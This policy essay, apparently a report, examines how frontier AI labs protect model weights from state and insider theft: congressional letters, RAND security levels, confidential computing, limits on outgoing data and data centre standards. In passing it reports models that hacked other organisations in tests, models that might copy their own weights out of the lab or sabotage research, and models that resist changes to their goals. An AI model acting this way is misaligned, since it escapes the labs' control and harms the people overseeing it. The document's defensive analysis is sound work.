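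Critics objected to how the government used this power. According to Liccardo's office, it gave no official public explanation. In a letter released by Senator Schiff's office (2026), senators warned that customers might avoid building American models into important work if access could disappear without notice. They added that the share price of a Chinese lab on a US trade blacklist roughly doubled after the suspension. That is weak evidence of the harm, since the price may have risen for other reasons. The general complaint about unexplained restrictions is stronger, because companies cannot prepare for a restriction if they do not know what will trigger it. The threat therefore gives them little guidance on which defences to build.

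### What legislators have asked the labs

In May 2025, the House Judiciary Committee held a hearing on possible remedies for the theft of model weights. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Nicholas Andersen, a cyber official in the first Trump administration, told the committee it might be time to treat AI infrastructure as critical infrastructure for cybersecurity purposes. Anthropic had asked for much the same two years earlier.

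In April 2026 another witness, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, said more bluntly that the United States could not protect its model weights if China's ruling party decided to take them. Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP publicised this warning from a conservative institution in *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses*. At the same hearing, Dmitri Alperovitch of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, another think tank, said leading AI researchers consistently gave him two reasons for China's rapid progress, distillation and access to American chips, neither of which is the theft of weights. Both witnesses can be right, because Mahmood was talking about what China could do and Alperovitch about what it had done.

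#### The Grassley–Banks letters

Later that month two Republican senators, Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks, wrote to nine companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. Banks's office published the text in *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026). The senators compare stealing weights to stealing a finished product instead of a blueprint. They also mention that a jury had convicted the former Google engineer whose case Aschenbrenner described.

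The senators asked nine questions and wanted answers by 26 May. The most important is whether the company believes it can "robustly secure" its weights and other sensitive knowledge against Chinese attackers and, if not, what it would need. A lab that answers yes may have to defend that claim after a breach, while one that answers no admits that it is vulnerable. They also asked:

- how each company vets and monitors people with privileged access, and how many such people it has
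- how many Chinese nationals it employs, how many of them can reach the weights, and which jobs are closed to them
- whether it would tell the government about a suspected theft by a foreign actor
- whether it would tell the government if one of its own models tried to copy out weights
- what help it wants from Congress or the government

Horowitz's firm gave no evidence when it treated Chinese staff as a security risk. Grassley and Banks justify counting them by citing a 2025 report, which found that Beijing pressures people abroad who have family or money in China. But the count would leave out an American citizen with parents in Shanghai, who is exposed to the same pressure, and include many Chinese nationals who may have no such ties. A company that relied on passports to judge risk would therefore miss some of the people at risk and offend many others.

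The questions about notification suggest that the senators did not know whether the companies would report a theft. They asked any company without a policy to say so and explain why. Grassley chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, so the companies had some reason to take the letter seriously, but it was a request, not a subpoena.

#### Khanna's letters

Ro Khanna, a Democrat who represents Silicon Valley, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (Musk's xAI) on 30 September 2026, the day after the White House accord. Alexandra Alper of Reuters, who saw the letters, reported in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that Khanna asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to get illegal access to the companies' model weights. He also asked what the companies do to prevent such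 thefts.

He gave two reasons: China could immediately wipe out the American lead by stealing an advanced model's weights, and a hostile non-state group that stole them could endanger all of humanity. Altman and Aschenbrenner stress the first danger, and Nevo stresses the second. Khanna also argued that no country's security and economic prospects had ever depended so heavily on the cybersecurity of a few companies.

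Khanna's request for a record of attempts addresses a lack of evidence throughout the debate. Aschenbrenner's case for slowing down depends on how much is leaking, which he could not measure, and Alper notes that there are few known cases of anyone malicious stealing weights. Figures from five labs would help, but they would include only the attempts the labs had noticed. A lab that reported no attempts might not interest spies, which is hard to believe of these five, or it might be bad at detecting them. To interpret the figures, Khanna would also need to know how well each company monitors its systems.

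The companies and the Chinese embassy did not immediately respond to Reuters. Khanna was the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, but his party was in the minority, so he could not compel anyone to answer. House Democrats had faced the same limit in August, when they wrote to the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, asking him to schedule open hearings with AI chief executives. They were concerned about models that had hacked other organisations during tests, according to the letter published by Representative Casar's office (2026).

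#### The House report of November 2026

On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese AI models. The report concludes that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and it recommends sharing information about threats, strengthening defences and imposing costs on "illicit extraction". But it is mainly about the spread of Chinese open-weight models through the American economy, which would remain a problem even if every American lab were perfectly secure.

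The chairmen urge early action on Chinese models by comparing them with equipment from the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE. In 2012 a House committee warned that the equipment threatened American networks, but small and rural carriers in particular kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Removing it later cost taxpayers a great deal. This is also a discouraging precedent for the letters to the labs, since a clear official warning did not stop companies from buying insecure equipment while it was cheaper.

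### Do companies have enough incentive already?

Opponents of security mandates say that labs do not need them, because a lab that loses its best model loses the value of its investment, and its managers, like the government, do not want China to dominate AI. They argue that if the government adds export controls on chips, American companies can stay ahead without burdensome rules.

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, answered this argument in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025), published on the national security website War on the Rocks. He objects that a commercial company cannot defend itself against a determined state, however much it wants to. He compares advanced labs with private nuclear facilities and bioweapons laboratories. He also rejects Dario Amodei's proposed compromise, which would require labs to publish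 their safety tests and plans for reducing risk. Arnold points out that transparency does not stop spies, though he values it and has written at length about the harm that government secrecy does.

Most of Arnold's evidence comes from an April 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI. It describes attacks costing less than $20,000 that could paralyse a data centre. That is far below the $1 million budget RAND gives an SL3 attacker for a single operation, though RAND's scale covers the theft of weights, not sabotage. The report also covers back doors in Chinese components and ways to infer a small model's architecture from its hardware's power use. Arnold says that Chinese intelligence "probably" already has access to weights and architectures. Like Aschenbrenner, he repeats Andreessen's Swiss cheese remark as a plain description of the labs.

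Arnold does not want military security everywhere. He proposes three tiers:

| Risk of the model | What the developer would have to do |
|---|---|
| Low | Very little, perhaps disclose enough for civil society to keep watch |
| Intermediate | Publish information about the model, test its safety, and keep weights and new algorithms secret under state enforcement |
| High | Use secure data centres that the government audits, treat models and methods as state secrets, and employ only people with federal clearance, who receive continuous security training |

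A task force of lab executives, independent scientists and security officials would decide where the tiers begin. It would consider factors including a model's ability to plan, to act on its own and to hold on to its goals when someone tries to change them. Arnold says protected data centres and supply chains take years to build, while models advance within months, so he thinks the work must start before anyone is sure a model belongs in the top tier.

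His argument about state attackers is good, but it shows only that labs lack the means to protect themselves. A lab that is willing but unable to protect itself needs help. To justify compulsion, he would have to show that labs choose to protect themselves less than they could.

There are two reasons to expect labs to spend less on security than society would want. First, as Aschenbrenner argued, a lab that slows down for security may lose ground to labs that don't. Second, most of the harm from a theft may fall on outsiders. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a theft would cost the lab $1 billion and everybody else $9 billion, and that better protection costs the lab $100 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a theft from 10 percent to 5 percent. The protection would save the lab an average of only $50 million a year, so a lab that considers only its own losses would not buy it,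 even though it would save society as a whole an average of $500 million a year.

On the same numbers, the government could persuade the lab to adopt the protection by paying a little more than $50 million of the annual cost. It could instead fine labs that go without the protection. If inspectors caught such a lab half the time, the fine would have to exceed $100 million a year. Making the lab liable for outsiders' losses would also work in principle, but only if victims could trace an attack to the stolen model and the lab could afford to pay them.

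Commercial incentives still have some effect. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work in 2026, apparently on its own initiative. If a theft would have cost the lab in the example $3 billion instead of $1 billion, it would have bought the protection without any pressure. The dispute is therefore about how a lab's own losses compare with the cost of the next improvement, which probably differs between levels of protection. Basic defences are cheap and guard against criminals who might hurt the lab directly, whereas defences against a state's best operations are expensive and the lab might never learn that it had needed them.

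### What could each instrument make a reluctant lab do?

The official demands so far use, or could lead to, several policy instruments. These instruments differ most in how they affect a lab that would rather spend money on training than on security.

| Instrument | What a reluctant lab would have to do | How it could remain badly protected |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary promise | Nothing | Interpret the promise generously |
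| Letter from a legislator | Nothing, without a subpoena | Reply in general terms |
| Disclosure law | Describe its defences and report the thefts it detects | Describe weak defences truthfully |
| Procurement condition | Meet a standard if it wants government business | Give up the contracts |
| Mandatory standard | Take the required measures, whoever its customers are | Satisfy the inspectors without stopping the spies |
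| Direct government help | Nothing, unless the help has conditions | Decline the help |

A useful test for these instruments is the legal standard for CFIUS agreements with companies, which must be effective, verifiable, and open to monitoring and enforcement. The September accord is weak on enforcement, and outsiders would struggle to verify compliance because companies need not publish their audits.

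Disclosure works best when somebody can act on what the lab discloses. Customers can hardly judge whether a lab would withstand an attack by Chinese intelligence, and a detailed public account of its defences would help attackers. A confidential report to a government agency avoids both problems, which was one merit of Biden's reporting requirement. Prompt notice of a theft is useful even if the lab does nothing else, because officials can warn likely victims and look for the thief.

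Governments can set procurement conditions without creating a new regulator. The Action Plan already proposed using them for another purpose, with the U.S. government contracting only with developers whose models are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". The government could require two-party control over weights in the same way. But the pressure on a lab would depend on how much it wants federal business. A lab that earned nearly all its revenue from private customers could refuse, unless the condition also applied to the cloud companies it depends on.

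A mandatory standard would also apply to that lab, but its requirements are hard to specify. A rule that labs must be "safe from state attackers" would be almost impossible to verify, because the absence of a known theft is weak evidence of security. Inspectors can check specific measures, such as two-party approval or a limit on how fast data can leave a server. But a list of measures goes out of date, and a lab that only wants to pass the inspection will do nothing beyond it. Red-teaming is a better check on whether the measures work, provided that the lab does not choose the experts who attack it.

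Government help is most useful to a lab that is willing but unable to protect itself, which is the case Arnold describes. An agency can tell the lab which groups are targeting its staff, or help it vet people for sensitive jobs. Arnold supports the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, a bipartisan bill that would have the National Security Agency's AI Security Center write a "playbook" for protecting highly sensitive AI systems. Labs could ignore the playbook. Arnold calls the bill a first step and says it will also need the cooperation of the FBI, which is responsible for catching spies in the United States.

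Governments can combine help with compulsion. Arnold presents federal spending on lab security as a "strategic co-investment", and the government could make its share conditional on audits. This resembles Khosla's idea of help that is both "given and required". Conditional funding would suit a measure that no lab can manage alone, such as protection at SL5. A simple requirement would be enough for two-party control, which Anthropic says even a small lab can afford, and taxpayers would not have to pay for it.

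## What would stronger protection consist of?

Two-party control is one of hundreds of security measures. A lab needs many of them at once, because a thief can choose the least defended route. RAND warned in 2024 that a thief could still steal a lab's model weights by taking a spare copy from a less secure machine, even if the lab's security was otherwise thorough.

### RAND's framework for SL3

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published on 25 August 2026, gives labs a standard list of 262 security controls against organised criminals and insiders. The controls address 31 ways of stealing weights that RAND rates as highly feasible. RAND's 2024 catalogue listed 38 ways, including some that no crime syndicate could attempt, such as a military takeover of the site. RAND designed the controls so that a lab could introduce them step by step within six to 12 months.

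RAND adapted the controls from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that many high-security organisations already use. Each entry is a short requirement, often with blanks for the organisation to fill in. An "overlay" fills in those blanks for a particular kind of system, so a company that already follows the catalogue only has to add what is different. NIST is preparing its own voluntary overlays for AI systems.

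*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft overlay of the same catalogue for SL5. Some of its entries show how a general requirement becomes a rule for an AI lab. A lab aiming only for SL3 could presumably fill in the blanks less strictly.

| Catalogue entry | General requirement | How the SL5 draft applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Dual authorisation | Two authorised people approve certain actions | Mainly for operations on protected models and the keys that unlock them; for operations on weights, one of the two must have the highest staff clearance |
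| Authorised software | A computer blocks every program that is not on an approved list | Only tested and digitally signed code runs next to the weights, and nobody can try out code there |
| Device authentication | A device proves its identity before it connects | AI chips identify themselves to one another before exchanging data |
| Access control vestibules | People enter through a space between two interlocking doors | Every entrance to and exit from a protected zone has one |
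| Human review | People check information that software cannot clear | People check incoming data that automated screening has flagged as possibly malicious |

The number of controls a lab has in place is a poor measure of its security. A lab with 250 of the 262 controls could be easy to steal from if the missing 12 all covered the same route of attack. In 2024, RAND's experts found it easier to agree on which measures belonged at each security level than on which contributed most to security.

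### Fewer copies and fewer people

A lab can start by moving every copy of the weights onto a few monitored systems with controlled access. RAND includes this step at SL2 because many other controls, including limits on who can access the weights, depend on the lab knowing where every copy is.

The lab can then reduce how many people can reach those copies. In Nevo's example, 50 employees who were each 98 percent trustworthy left about a 64 percent chance of a theft. With ten such employees, the chance falls to about 18 percent. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how far to go. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless access was limited to the low tens of people, while others thought such a deep cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified.

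The disagreement matters less if people can use a model without being able to copy it. Researchers usually need only the model's answers or measurements of its internal workings, rather than a copy of its weights. At SL3, RAND calls for authorised users to work through a software interface that makes copying harder. The interface's code should be simple and use as little outside software as possible, because any flaw in it could expose the weights. With a good interface, for example, 500 people could use a model that only ten could copy.

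Two-party approval is most useful for those ten. Thiergart and colleagues suggest enforcing it technically, for example by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can unlock the weights alone. This is stronger than a rule that employees must ask a colleague, because an employee who doesn't ask still has only part of the key.

RAND judged in May 2024 that labs could achieve all its priority measures within a year, though none was yet in wide use. Besides those above, the measures included programmes against insider threats, hiring outside experts to test defences by attacking them, and confidential computing, a way to protect the weights while a model is running.

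### Encryption in storage and in use

Weights are easier to protect with encryption in storage than in use. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends building the storage encryption into the hardware. Someone who steals a disk then can't read the weights without the key. But a chip needs the unencrypted weights to run the model, so ordinary encryption doesn't protect them on a working server.

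Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. The chip decrypts the weights in a protected area that the rest of the computer cannot read. In the design that Thiergart and colleagues describe, it works roughly like this:

1. The chip records what software it loads when it starts.
2. It signs the record with a key built into the hardware, which proves that the chip is genuine.
3. The system that holds the weights checks the record to make sure that the chip is running only approved software.
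4. If the check succeeds, that system sends the weights in encrypted form.
5. The chip decrypts them internally, and encrypts any data again before the rest of the computer can reach it.

With confidential computing, a hacker who had taken over a server or a technician at the cloud provider would see only encrypted data. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed in 2024 that the technique was a strategic next step towards protecting model weights, although it was not yet ready for commercial use.

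Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in 2026. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend partly on the computer's main processor to keep their memory private, and chipmakers' security claims exclude physical attacks. Current designs also can't prevent an attacker from combining several approved operations to get data out. Even a perfect chip would only enforce the list of approved software, so the lab would still have to guard against an employee getting a malicious program onto that list.

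### Limits on outgoing data

A lab can also make use of the file's size. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over the network, however they broke in. The defence works even if the lab doesn't know which of its systems the attacker has entered.

Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Dividing that by the speed of the outgoing connection gives the time a thief needs. A thief who used the whole connection would crowd out everyone else's traffic and probably attract attention, so the last column shows the time needed using only a tenth of it.

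| Limit on outgoing data | Using the whole connection | Using a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.9 days |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days | 18.5 days |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 185 days |

The theft could be completed overnight at 1 gigabit per second, but at 10 megabits per second the security team would have weeks or months to notice it.

The extra time helps only if somebody notices. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Nevo described the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers working for Russian intelligence had access to government and company networks for about 14 months before anyone caught them. That would be long enough to copy the file even at the slowest rate in the table. A limit on total data would be safer than a limit on speed alone. A cap of 10 gigabytes, for instance, would let out only 0.5 percent of the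 file.

#### Would the limit get in the way of customers?

The model's answers to customers have to leave by the same route, and RAND's experts argued heatedly about restricting outgoing data. Some thought labs could do it without much harm to legitimate users and considered it an extremely useful defence. Others thought it would not work and would do severe harm.

Both sides could be right about different services. An answer of 500 words is about 3,000 bytes of plain text, so a connection of 10 megabits per second can carry roughly 400 answers a second, or 36 million a day, which is plenty for a research team or a modest text service. A service that sent a billion such answers a day would need about 280 megabits per second, and at that speed someone could copy out the whole file in 16 hours. Images and video would need far more bandwidth.

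Compression helps the defender because, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* points out, ordinary language compresses very well, whereas weights are generally harder to compress. If the larger service could shrink its answers to a tenth of their size, it could also cut the limit to a tenth. A thief who could not compress the weights would then need almost a week instead of 16 hours.

The paper also sketches a more radical arrangement for the most capable models. A weaker model would write the full answers and send the stronger one only questions that need very short replies. A much tighter limit could then protect the stronger model's weights. Customers would probably get somewhat worse answers, since the stronger model would no longer write them.

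*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that Anthropic already limits outgoing data, and proposes a further rule that no message may leave the server unless it answers a request from outside. This would stop a program hidden on the server from sending out data unprompted. A thief could still send requests, so the paper combines the rule with monitoring and identity checks on users.

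#### What the limit leaves open

RAND wants hardware to enforce the limit at SL4, because a software limit does little to stop an attacker who controls that software. The limit must also cover every connection. IAPS distinguishes a data centre's main network from the separate one that technicians use to manage the machines, and weights can leave through either.

The bandwidth limit gives almost no protection to algorithmic secrets. A 100-kilobyte document describing a training method takes less than a tenth of a second to send over a 10-megabit connection. RAND also notes that this knowledge is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, so a lot of it can leave the lab without crossing its network.

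A thief can also bypass the network by carrying out a disk, or copy the weights from another site with weaker controls. Distillation uses the model's ordinary answers, which the limit is designed to let through, and a saboteur may not need to take anything out.

### Checks on suppliers and staff

The SolarWinds attack also shows why a lab has to consider its suppliers' security as well as its own. Installing software updates promptly is normally good security practice, but hackers had hidden a backdoor in updates from the company SolarWinds, and 18,000 organisations installed them. The hackers then picked more than 200 of these organisations for closer attention, including Microsoft and the Pentagon.

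At SL3, a lab keeps an inventory of the software it uses and expects its suppliers to be about as secure as it is. Thiergart and colleagues also want it to test hardware for counterfeits and signs of tampering. AI chips are a particular worry because, according to Nevo, their built-in software usually goes unaudited.

Labs also take in training data from outside, and someone could have planted material in it to corrupt a model. Thiergart and colleagues want all external data held in a separate area until it passes screening. They acknowledge that this is one of the weakest parts of their plan. Nobody yet knows how to reliably detect such material when a skilled attacker has made it, so some may get through.

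For staff, they propose five levels of clearance. People at the lowest level get basic background checks. Those at the highest level are interviewed, as are people who know them. The lab then closely monitors these employees' work on protected systems and restricts what they may do after they leave. The levels are based on what a person can access, which leaves open how to judge whether a particular person is trustworthy.

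Thiergart and colleagues describe this as the closest a private company can feasibly come to a government security clearance, and they are unsure whether it is enough. A company can check an applicant's record and call former employers, but it ordinarily can't ask an intelligence agency whether the applicant has been in contact with a foreign spy.

### What SL4 and SL5 add

Each of RAND's levels includes everything below it. The table gives examples from the 2024 study of how the measures become stricter.

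| | SL3 | SL4 adds | SL5 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage of weights | A few central systems and dedicated devices | Isolated storage with protection against eavesdropping | A completely isolated network |
| Outgoing data | Interfaces that make copying harder | A limit that hardware enforces | Hardware that disables most communication |
| Premises | Constant guards or locks, and searches for intruders and hidden devices | More guards, a log of all access, no personal devices near the weights | Supervision of everyone who enters |
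| Suppliers | A software inventory and security-minded purchasing | Audits of the code in all hardware | Only in-house products or extremely reliable suppliers |
| Staff | A programme against insider threats | Occasional tests of employees' integrity | Protection for executives and others who handle sensitive material |
| Independent layers of defence | Two | Four | Eight |

The main reason for the extra layers is that state attackers have many "zero-days", flaws that a product's maker doesn't yet know about and so hasn't fixed. A criminal group might have one or two. RAND argues that an attacker with 50 may also be able to exploit a flaw in the monitoring software that should detect the break-in. RAND's SL4 measures therefore no longer rely on software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points.

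If layers of security are independent and an attacker has an even chance of getting through each one, the chance of getting through all of them is 25 percent for two layers, about 6 percent for four and about 0.4 percent for eight. But if the same administrator can switch off all eight, they give little more protection than one layer against somebody who has bribed that administrator.

#### How an SL5 network might work

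Thiergart and colleagues describe how a lab could organise its research at SL5. Their draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that includes security engineers from frontier labs. Thiergart and colleagues thank the heads of security at OpenAI and other companies for their contributions, but these contributors don't necessarily endorse the whole draft.

The lab would run its research on an air-gapped network. Smaller areas within the network, called weight enclaves, would hold the protected models. The lab would train and run these models in the enclaves, where only approved code could run. Researchers could experiment more freely in the rest of the network. AI systems that carry out research could too, but only in confined environments with few privileges.

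The air-gapped network could include several buildings. Researchers in San Francisco might use a data centre in another state if both sites met the same standard. The link between them would pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one would not expose the traffic. Thiergart and colleagues are not certain that even this would protect a long-distance link from a government attacker.

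Each weight enclave would have to be in a single building, with a hardware limit on how much data could leave it. Anything over the limit would travel on encrypted disks. This could prevent labs from training one model across several sites, which normally requires the sites to exchange huge amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues mention sending the training updates by disk once a day, but call the idea speculative.

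They designed the air-gapped network mainly for a lab whose models are close to automating AI research. Such a model could be very valuable even with no outside customers. If the lab also sold access to the model over the internet, it would need a copy outside the air gap, and a thief would target that copy. RAND exempts models in commercial use from complete isolation. It wants specialised devices to protect them, but says these devices need more research and development.

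The draft also treats a misaligned AI model as a kind of insider threat, since it might sabotage research or copy itself out of the lab's systems. The draft contains no measures specifically for this danger. Many of the defences against states would help, but a model that does the lab's research necessarily has some access to sensitive work.

### Why SL5 would take years and need the state

A lab can reach SL3 fairly quickly because much of the work is changing settings, permissions and working practices. SL5 also needs chips and buildings that don't exist yet. Chipmakers take years to develop new security features, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that a lab cannot influence a chip's design once the architecture is fixed. A building's shielding and secure enclosure have to be built in from the start.

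The task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to do so. Labs would start on the slow parts now and could postpone the disruptive ones, such as moving research behind an air gap, until a model seemed to require them. This would avoid much of the slowdown in research in the meantime, but labs might then have to make the decision when competitive pressure is strongest.

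RAND's view that SL5 would probably need help from the national security community rests partly on knowledge and powers that companies lack. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, gives several examples of what the US government could contribute:

- **Testing.** The National Security Agency, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems every three months, using zero-days, physical intrusion and deception. Commercial testers cannot reproduce a state's methods.
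- **Technology.** The government has ways of making hardware resistant to tampering that it has so far been reluctant to share.
- **Screening.** Stricter checks on staff may require exceptions to employment law, for which the rules for nuclear power offer a precedent.
- **Supply chains.** The Commerce Department would trace components from factory to data centre, including the shipping routes on which somebody could tamper with them.

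Nevo also says that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against a top-priority state operation. He proposes starting with small prototypes that would run models but not do their main training. A model found to be dangerous only after training could be moved to one of them. Full-scale sites would follow, which the government would own and run in partnership with companies, much as it does with the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

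These sites would cost tens of billions of dollars. That is a lot for security research, but less so compared with what companies spend on AI data centres. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2025) reports that the backers of Project Stargate alone pledged $500 billion in 2025. Money may therefore be less of an obstacle than the time needed to design and build secure facilities.

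State ownership of a few secure sites would also fall well short of the nationalisation that Andreessen ridiculed. A company could keep its ordinary business and use the government's building only for its most sensitive models, though it would depend on the government for access to them.

Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official, has a similar view of what is missing. Gupta reports her saying that labs would need to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control of their supply chains and give fewer employees access. She also thinks they need the government to provide classified threat assessments and expertise.

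### Protecting the data centre

Some of these measures are hard for a lab to carry out alone, because the company that owns the data centre controls the building, the power supply and many of the technicians. The lab needs either its own building or a supplier it can hold to a standard.

Existing ratings are a poor guide to how well a data centre would resist spies. Lee describes a widely used system that sorts data centres into four tiers by their power, cooling, cabling, spare equipment and physical security. The tiers measure how well a centre keeps running when something fails. A Tier 4 data centre may stay online through a power cut and still fall far short of SL4, despite the similar name.

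#### Walls, doors and emissions

The SL5 draft borrows most of its building rules from the American standard for rooms that hold highly classified intelligence. All equipment connected to protected information would be in a "red zone", whose walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier. The draft bans wireless devices there and allows windows only where safety rules require them. Two people with the highest clearance would have to be present, and anyone without that clearance, including repair staff, would need a constant escort. Sensors would cover the entrances and the interior. Where sensitive material was out in the open, guards would have to respond to an alarm within five minutes.

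The barrier also has to stop signals from leaking out. Nevo gives a textbook example in the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published. One common encryption method uses two kinds of calculation that draw different amounts of electricity, so someone who measures the power supply closely may be able to work out the secret key. Shielding blocks radio emissions, and separate power equipment hides the pattern of power use. Thiergart and colleagues require further shielding for the racks that hold protected models.

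People calling for stronger security have not settled which building rules a lab should adopt. A lab that only wants to protect its weights and encryption keys needs fewer of them than one that also wants to prevent sabotage or the theft of research methods. For example, soundproof walls do little to protect a 2-terabyte file of weights, but they would make it harder to overhear researchers discussing a training method.

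#### Keeping the site running

Sabotage is also a physical danger. Lee notes that a five-hour failure of network equipment, with no attacker involved, cost Amazon's cloud business $34 million in revenue in 2021. A saboteur who could repeat such a failure might do more harm than a thief, particularly if hospitals or the armed forces relied on the site. The weak point may also be a supplier outside the building. In 2024 a ransomware gang broke into Bender, a German company that supplies power equipment to data centres.

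Lee sorts threats into six layers: hardware, networks and storage, models and data, software, physical access, and geopolitics. The same asset often needs protection in several layers. For example, hackers can steal training data over the network, an intruder can take it from the building, and a foreign government can organise either theft. Lee wants technical measures, company policy and national rules for each layer, and thinks governments should focus on giving operators incentives to do the work. The framework is a useful checklist, but it draws on only five expert interviews, along with more than 100 written sources, and doesn't rank the threats.

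Protection against sabotage can conflict with protection against theft. Spare copies of the weights at other sites would let a lab recover from a fire or an attack, but each copy gives thieves another target. RAND mostly favours secrecy at SL5. It would allow no backup method for recovering a lost encryption key, and would forbid technicians from connecting an outside device to the isolated network even to fix an urgent fault. A lab that used its model only for research could probably accept these rules, but a hospital that depended on the model might prefer a greater risk of theft to a longer outage.

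#### What IAPS recommends

IAPS found that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centres. Grunewald and Brass Gershovich make four recommendations:

- **Write a standard.** NIST would develop it with intelligence agencies and industry, starting with current good practice and working up to protection against states. Governments could then require it in purchasing and export rules, and companies could use it to show insurers and customers how secure they are.
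- **Pay for research.** Governments would fund neglected work on AI chips that don't leak information through their emissions, trustworthy hardware supply chains, and ways to stop the theft of weights.
- **Share information about incidents.** AI companies and governments would tell each other about attacks and near misses. OpenAI did not report the 2023 break-in to its staff forum because it believed the intruder had no connection to a foreign government, a judgement that an intelligence agency might have been better able to make.
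- **Move supply chains out of China.** Governments would identify which important components come from there and find more trusted sources. Besides the danger of tampering, China could cut off supplies.

The SL5 draft partly provides the standard they want, but it is a voluntary first version for the most sensitive systems. Most data centres would need to meet the less demanding stages first. If Nevo is right that no existing site can meet SL5, a purchasing rule based on it today would exclude them all.

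Grunewald and Brass Gershovich want governments to act soon because companies are building data centres at record speed, and adding protection afterwards costs more and is sometimes impossible. They also expect sites outside the West to be especially vulnerable, and power shortages and slow permits are pushing some projects there. The US government could make security a condition of exporting chips to those sites, but it would need inspectors there to check that operators complied.

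## How well protected are the leading labs now?

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, the level RAND defines for protection against crime syndicates and insiders. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, according to the Reuters summary in Daily Sabah. Reuters said it could not verify the report. If the rating is right, both companies can keep out most criminals, but a state that made a serious effort could probably steal their models.

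### Who rated the labs, and how?

Two named former White House officials backed the criticism. Gupta quotes Brianna Rosen, who has studied both companies' security practices, as saying that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". According to 聯合新聞網's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭大陸駭客入侵風險高*, a Taiwanese account of the report, Rosen is now head of research at IAPS, the think tank that wants a security standard for AI data centres. She knows the subject well, but her employer has a position on it.

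Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who once led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, said the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more". She also sees a mismatch between what they say about the dangers of AI and what they spend on cybersecurity. RAND thanked her as one of the experts who contributed to the 2024 study behind the scale.

Anthropic disputed the paper's description of the assessments because RAND had made them without access to Anthropic's internal systems, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. Anthropic also said it had invested heavily in protecting its weights. OpenAI did not immediately reply to Reuters, and neither Gupta nor Faisal quotes a response from the company.

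The objection is partly reasonable. Whether a lab meets SL3 depends on facts that outsiders can rarely check, such as how many employees can copy the weights or whether a limit on outgoing data covers every connection. RAND may have missed good defences that Anthropic doesn't disclose, or may equally have given it credit for controls that work badly in practice. An outside assessment is therefore too rough to establish whether a lab is at SL3 or slightly below it.

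The objection matters less for the gap between SL3 and SL4, which determines whether a state can get in. Anthropic, which does have access to its own systems, had already said in August that it could not promise to stop the most capable state attackers.

The ratings that the *Financial Times* reported cover only OpenAI and Anthropic. attacksurfaceai's *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes the security of frontier AI companies as a whole as "broadly equivalent" to SL3. A single rating for the whole industry probably hides large differences between companies. Aschenbrenner, for example, thought in 2024 that Google's security was probably the best of any AI lab's, and the newer labs have had far less time to build theirs.

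### What Anthropic says about its own defences

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report*, published on 14 August 2026, includes an appendix on the security of the company's model weights. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post about the report on the security blog rud.is, summarises which attackers Anthropic's ASL-3 protections are meant to stop.

| Attackers in scope | Attackers out of scope |
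|---|---|
| Cybercriminal groups | Sophisticated insiders |
| Hacktivists, who break into systems for a political cause | State attackers who use new chains of zero-days, meaning several unknown flaws one after another |
| Corporate spies | |

Anthropic says that no frontier AI developer, including itself, can currently stop the attackers in the right-hand column. According to Faisal, this admission applies to Anthropic's security for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, which it released in 2025.

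Calling an attacker out of scope means only that Anthropic does not claim its protections are good enough to stop them. Such an attacker may still fail, since measures like two-party approval make theft harder for any insider, however sophisticated. The table does not list state attackers who use only known flaws as either in scope or out of scope, yet a state has no reason to use up an unknown flaw when a known one will work.

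ASL-3 falls somewhat short of SL3 because it does not cover insiders, which may help to explain Rosen's remark. But Anthropic may do more than its standard requires, and so could still be at SL3.

Anthropic's statement about other developers deserves less weight than its statement about itself, because Anthropic can't inspect its competitors' servers and its own shortcomings look less serious if everybody shares them. Its claim about competitors is still plausible, since Nevo also thinks no existing facility can run frontier AI at full scale and defend it against a top-priority state operation.

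#### Ten controls, six of them with hidden caveats

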